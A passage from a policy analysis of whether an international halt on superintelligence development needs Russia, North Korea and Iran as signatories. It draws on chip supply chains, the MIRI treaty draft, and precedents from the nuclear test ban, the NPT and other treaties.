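| Inability | No superintelligence from that state while the inability lasts | Most countries today |

### The case that inability is enough

A state that can't train a dangerous model adds nothing directly to the world's safety by promising not to. MIRI argues that many of the problems non-parties could pose disappear if they don't have the chips. The supply chain for AI chips depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and on SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron for fast memory. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, an outsider would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware.

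On this view, a halt needs signatures only from countries that make advanced chips or already own very many of them. Russia, North Korea and Iran do neither. Russia's known stock of about 9,400 H100-equivalents is 5% of one American cluster. A smaller membership would also let the coalition act faster, since fewer governments could block a decision.

The coalition has to keep a holdout unable to build superintelligence and also know that it has succeeded, which is difficult. An industry count of Russian chips in March 2025 could not account for about 2,600 of the H100s that one Indian company had shipped. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could ask a non-party for information, but the non-party would have no duty to answer. Scher and colleagues also encourage members to watch non-parties but do not require it.

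These countries' inability to build superintelligence can also end quickly. Two days of Huawei's chip output might double Russia's computing power, and better algorithms would make the chips Russia already has more useful. A coalition that relied only on this inability would have to control other countries' exports for as long as the halt lasted.

### MIRI's two statements

Two statements by MIRI researchers seem to conflict. Scher and colleagues write that an effective halt "must extend to all countries", while a MIRI post about non-parties concludes that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker".

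Scher and colleagues mean that development has to stop everywhere, while the post's point is that not every government has to sign. Enforcement is supposed to stop development in the states that don't. The coalition would persuade reluctant states or suppress their projects, through chip denial and, if that failed, protective actions.

How well sanctions and sabotage work depends on the state. The post calls North Korea and Iran good historical examples of how to deal with countries that seek dangerous technology, because most of the world sanctioned North Korea and foreign governments sabotaged Iran's programme. But Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences were not enough to stop North Korea from building its bombs. Iran has no known bomb, but nobody outside the country can say where all its enriched uranium is.

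Russia is a harder case than either example. The coalition could not safely attack a Russian data centre, so it would have to rely on keeping chips out. If China kept supplying them, only Russia's own consent could extend the halt to Russia. The two statements are therefore compatible only for states whose chip supply the coalition controls. MIRI also accepts that a pause cannot fully remove the risk without global coverage, so partial adoption would leave some danger even if it were well enforced.

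### Critics of a halt and advocates of small coalitions

Scher and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as advocates of racing ahead while slowing opponents. Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) gives a reason to think that holdouts would defeat a halt. If two countries cut their nuclear arsenals from tens of thousands of weapons to thousands, a third country that builds a few bombs can't dominate them, but it can if they cut to zero. Aschenbrenner thought an AI treaty would be unstable in the same way as disarming to zero, because a lead of months might be decisive and every government would fear that another was about to break out.

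The comparison fits the United States and China better than it fits an outsider. Under the MIRI draft, the leaders would keep their existing models and chips. Russia would have to spend years catching up before it could overtake them, which would give the leaders time to respond. Aschenbrenner's objection gets stronger as an outsider approaches the level at which the leaders stopped.

Other critics doubt that members would stay united. Some researchers who favour continuing to build more capable AI slowly and under supervision say that regimes like this often broke down in war games they ran. This is weak evidence, because war games depend heavily on who plays and what the organisers assume, but it is consistent with the collapse of New START and the INF Treaty. Another objection is that governments that see no danger in superintelligence would regard enforcement against non-members as a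 power grab.

The argument for small coalitions is older than the debate on AI. Moisés Naím, a Venezuelan writer and former minister, argued in 2009 that global negotiations kept failing because they included everyone. He proposed inviting the smallest number of countries that could have the largest effect on a problem. Only a few countries would be needed to have that effect on AI chips.

In 2024, Amodei proposed that a small coalition of democracies secure the chip supply chain, delay their adversaries' access to it and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them. His coalition was meant to develop AI faster, but the same reasoning about supply applies to a halt, because countries that control the chips don't need the agreement of countries that lack them. A halt would fail without China, which has its own chipmakers and frontier companies and supplies 90% of Russia's imports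 of sanctioned technology. The smallest coalition that could enforce a halt therefore has to include China, but it could do without Russia.

### How harmless outsiders could weaken the members

Suppose that none of the three could ever build a superintelligence. They could still damage a halt by changing what its members do.

A member that wanted to cheat could move the banned work to a country inspectors can't enter. Scher and colleagues wrote their research rules for cases such as a company in one country that employs someone in another to operate chips in a third. Each member government would have to stop the part on its territory, but a non-party would have no such duty. The NPT had the same gap. Pakistan never joined, and A. Q. Khan, working there, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea while all three were members. Of the potential holdouts, Russia would be the most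 useful host for secret AI research, since it has data centres, engineers and experienced security services.

**Relocation.** Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, who headed Amazon's research on artificial general intelligence, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a giant amount of computing power. If he was right, fifteen of them moving to one country would give it at least a tenth of the world's supply. MIRI wants member countries to arrest researchers who do banned work abroad and to discourage travel to "rogue states". Neither measure would work on a researcher who left for good. A halt would also put many Russian emigrants out of work, and some might go home.

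The coalition could demand up to twenty short-notice inspections a year in each member state but none in a non-party, which it would have to monitor through satellites, spies and defectors. Washington and Beijing, which already have large intelligence services, would do most of this work. North Korea is so closed that monitoring it would be expensive for a country of its size.

**Fear of an unseen project.** Members would also worry about what they hadn't found. Suppose a government believes there is a 10% chance that Russia has a secret project. If searchers find nothing for t years, and would have missed a real project with probability m in each year, the government should lower its estimate to

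0.1 × m^t / (0.1 × m^t + 0.9)

In the five secret weapons programmes described earlier, the average time to discovery was 8.6 years, which gives m a value of about 0.89. After five years without a discovery, the estimate would fall only from 10% to about 6%. If inspectors and spies had a 50% chance of finding a project each year, it would fall to 0.3%. If Russia kept inspectors out, it could therefore worry its neighbours nearly as much without a secret project as with one.

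Governments have acted on exaggerated fears of a rival's progress. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961 American intelligence used satellite photographs to estimate that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers, but by then the United States had already expanded its own programme. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders in a halt might have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

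A government that dislikes a halt could cite the countries outside it as its reason to leave. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that set limits for rich countries without requiring commitments from developing ones. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted China and India. Egypt has never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention and gives Israel's absence from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as its reason. Both governments may have had other reasons for staying out, but the outsiders gave them an argument that voters or allies would accept.

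MIRI expects companies in non-party states to undercut firms that pay for compliance, and expects those firms to then lobby against joining. This matters little for Russia, North Korea and Iran, which sell few AI services abroad. Russia could do more harm by publishing models, as Sber already does. If a Russian company outside the halt someday published a model better than the best ones the halt allows, people in member states could run it on their own chips.

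Signing would reduce these effects only if the state also let inspectors in. If Russia joined without allowing inspections, it would have a duty to expel banned researchers, but nobody could check whether it had done so, and the fear of a hidden project would remain.

### The test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has not taken effect because its founders made ratification by certain countries compulsory, and some of them have held out. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states on a list have ratified it, according to CTBTO, the organisation set up to run it. The list consists of countries that had nuclear reactors when diplomats negotiated the treaty, including Russia, North Korea and Iran. North Korea never signed, Iran signed but never ratified, and Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023.

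The other absentees are the United States, China, Egypt and Israel, which signed but have not ratified, and India and Pakistan, which have not signed, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature, though Kommersant reported that 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, most recently Tonga in July 2026.

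Several governments wanted this rule for their own reasons. The United States would have accepted ratification by the five recognised nuclear powers plus a certain number of others, according to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*. China insisted on including India, Israel and Pakistan. Russia would not join without China's agreement, and Britain also insisted on a strict rule. India had said it would let others adopt the treaty without it, but changed its position once its own ratification became a condition. The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which acts only by consensus, failed to agree in August 1996. The treaty's supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026).

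The rule let each listed state use the others' refusals as an excuse. Russia said it revoked its ratification to match the United States, which its foreign ministry blames for keeping the treaty out of force. The revocation raised the number of missing states from eight to nine, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. Supporters can only appeal to the absentees, as they did in a joint declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, that expressed regret over the revocation and urged the nine to ratify. Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban organisation, wants the United States, Russia and China to ratify together so that none has to go first.

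Yet the nuclear test ban has largely worked. Countries conducted about 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and have conducted fewer than a dozen confirmed tests since. North Korea carried out six of those, and India and Pakistan the rest. None of the three has signed the treaty. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, called the result half a loaf for the treaty's supporters, because the recognised nuclear powers stopped testing but the treaty never entered into force.

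This is good evidence that a ban can restrain states without formally binding them, but the test ban is easier to monitor from abroad than a halt would be. Shock waves from an underground explosion travel through the whole planet, so the treaty's monitoring network can detect a test in North Korea without North Korea's permission. More than 90% of the network's 337 planned sites are working, according to Kommersant. Instruments outside Russia could detect a training run there only through the heat and power use of a very large cluster.

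The missing signatures matter when a test might be too small for the network to detect. Since 2019 the US State Department has voiced concern about possible tests of this kind by Russia and China. Inspectors could settle such a dispute by visiting the site, but the treaty allows visits only once it is in force. In October 2025 Trump accused both countries of testing in secret and said the United States would test "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would test only if Washington did so first. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, has warned that one test could lead to others, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). A halt without inspections would probably face such accusations often, since small training runs are much easier to hide than small explosions.

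### The NPT's absent states

The founders of the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not wait for every nuclear-armed state to join. The treaty took effect in March 1970, after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and 40 other states had ratified it. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, joined only in 1992. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left. The treaty now has about 190 members.

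No member has left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, but their absence has caused trouble. Members have argued about Israel for decades, and their 2015 review conference ended without an agreed document because of a dispute over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear fuel and technology without joining the treaty, though many members had expected such access to be a reward for giving up the bomb. Russia or Iran might hope for a similar exemption if it stayed outside a halt long enough.

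The NPT has kept the number of nuclear-armed states much lower than many people expected in the 1960s, but a halt would have to do better. Since 1970, four states have built their first bomb while outside the treaty or after leaving it, an average of one every 14 years: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. (South Africa dismantled its bombs before joining in 1991. Israel is not counted because it probably had a bomb before 1970.) If a halt failed as often, and failures came at random, the chance of lasting t years without a failure would be exp(−t / 14).

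| Length of halt | Chance of no failure at the NPT's rate |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 87% |
| 10 years | 49% |
| 30 years | 12% |

To have a 90% chance of lasting 30 years, the coalition could average only one failure every 285 years or so, a twentieth of the NPT's rate. These figures are not forecasts, because the two cases differ. A medium-sized country can build a bomb with 1940s technology and its own uranium, while nobody yet knows how to build a superintelligence. The NPT's members also tolerated Pakistan's programme for much of the 1980s because they needed its help in Afghanistan, and a coalition that feared extinction ought to be stricter. But the NPT could survive four failures, whereas Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence built by a non-signatory to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

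### Rules for entry into force

Treaties differ in whose ratification they need before they take effect.

| Treaty | Who had to ratify | Time from opening to taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Three named states and 40 others | 20 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 states | 4 years and 3 months |
| Nuclear test ban | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | Any 50 states | 3 years and 4 months |

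If a treaty takes effect once a set number of countries join, whichever they are, it can end up binding the wrong ones. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is in force, but no nuclear-armed state belongs to it. A halt signed by 50 countries without advanced chips would have the same problem. The test ban treaty has the opposite problem, because any state named in its rule can keep it from taking effect.

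The Chemical Weapons Convention is the most encouraging precedent for starting without the holdouts. It took effect in April 1997 without Russia, Iran or North Korea. Members had agreed to restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gave Russia and Iran a reason to ratify quickly. Both did so that November, but North Korea has not joined.

Whether a halt takes effect could also depend on how much of the world's computing power the ratifying countries hold, instead of how many countries ratify. The Montreal Protocol had a similar rule, requiring eleven ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the restricted gases. The required share has to be low enough that the treaty doesn't depend on any reluctant state. The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions.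 Once the United States, with 36%, refused to ratify, the treaty could not take effect without Russia, which had 17%. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia's share of the world's AI chips is so small that a rule based on computing power would give it no such leverage.

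A sensible rule would bring a halt into force once the United States and China had joined, along with countries holding a set share of the world's chips and chipmaking capacity. That share should be high enough to require the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Taiwan needs a separate arrangement, because Beijing would not accept its signature as a state. Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent, since IAEA inspectors work in Taiwan although it isn't a member of the agency. Members could also start counting chips before the halt took effect, as monitors for the nuclear test ban began work without that treaty being in force.

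### Two, ten and thirty years

The table lists the minimum a halt would need from each state and how that state would probably act if it didn't join. Both are judgements based on the evidence on chips, statements and treaties.

| State | 2 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Inability; free-rider or spoiler | Inspection, unless China keeps chips out; spoiler | Inspection; possible racer |
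| North Korea | Inability; free-rider | Inability, if nobody gives it chips; free-rider | Inspection; possible racer |
| Iran | Inability; free-rider | Inability, with close watching; free-rider | Inspection; possible racer |

A two-year halt should not wait for Russia, North Korea or Iran to sign. Even if Russia gathered its known chips in one place, it would need two to three years to match Grok 4, and a model at that level is not dangerous enough to matter. Negotiating Russia's membership could take most of that time. Russia would be more likely to obstruct the halt, by vetoing UN measures or taking in foreign researchers, than to build dangerous AI itself. The coalition's main task with all three countries would be to stop them from buying chips for later use.

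Whether a ten-year halt needs Russia's signature depends on China and on the ban on research. If the research ban worked, Russia's current chips would need nearly 15 years to complete a training run equivalent to 100 times Grok 4's. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, they would need about six. Russia would also have to replace its chips at least once, so a Chinese refusal to sell would hurt it more each year. If China didn't refuse, the coalition would need inspectors in Russian data centres.

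Russia would probably ask for a real say in return for joining. In September 2026 the Russian state news site Vesti reported the historian Andrei Sidorov's complaint that Washington and Beijing had invited nobody else to their AI dialogue (*Историк отметил важность участия России в диалоге США и Китая по вопросу ИИ*). Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council could amend the agreement by its own consensus, while other members could only recommend changes, which the Council could ignore. As an ordinary member, Russia would be accepting rules that Washington and Beijing could later rewrite without it. It might agree more readily to limited inspections under a separate agreement, like India's with the IAEA, than to membership.

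North Korea and Iran could remain unable to build superintelligence for ten years if nobody helped them. A Russian gift of a few dozen servers would matter more than either state's signature, which is another reason Russia's cooperation is important. Iran would need closer monitoring than North Korea because it has more engineers, more trading partners and sites that inspectors have not seen since the bombing.

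A 30-year halt could not rely on any of these states remaining unable to develop superintelligence. At the slowest rate of progress considered earlier, Russia could complete a training run equivalent to 10,000 times Grok 4's in about 26 years with its present fleet, provided it kept replacing worn-out chips. With faster progress, smaller fleets could do the same. The coalition would therefore need to see inside data centres in all three countries. Signatures alone would be a poor substitute, because governments change their minds or are replaced. Russia signed and ratified the nuclear test ban, then withdrew its ratification, all within 27 years. Iran ratified the NPT under a monarchy that was overthrown nine years later. North Korea has been the most hostile to inspectors, so a very long halt would have the most difficulty getting access there.
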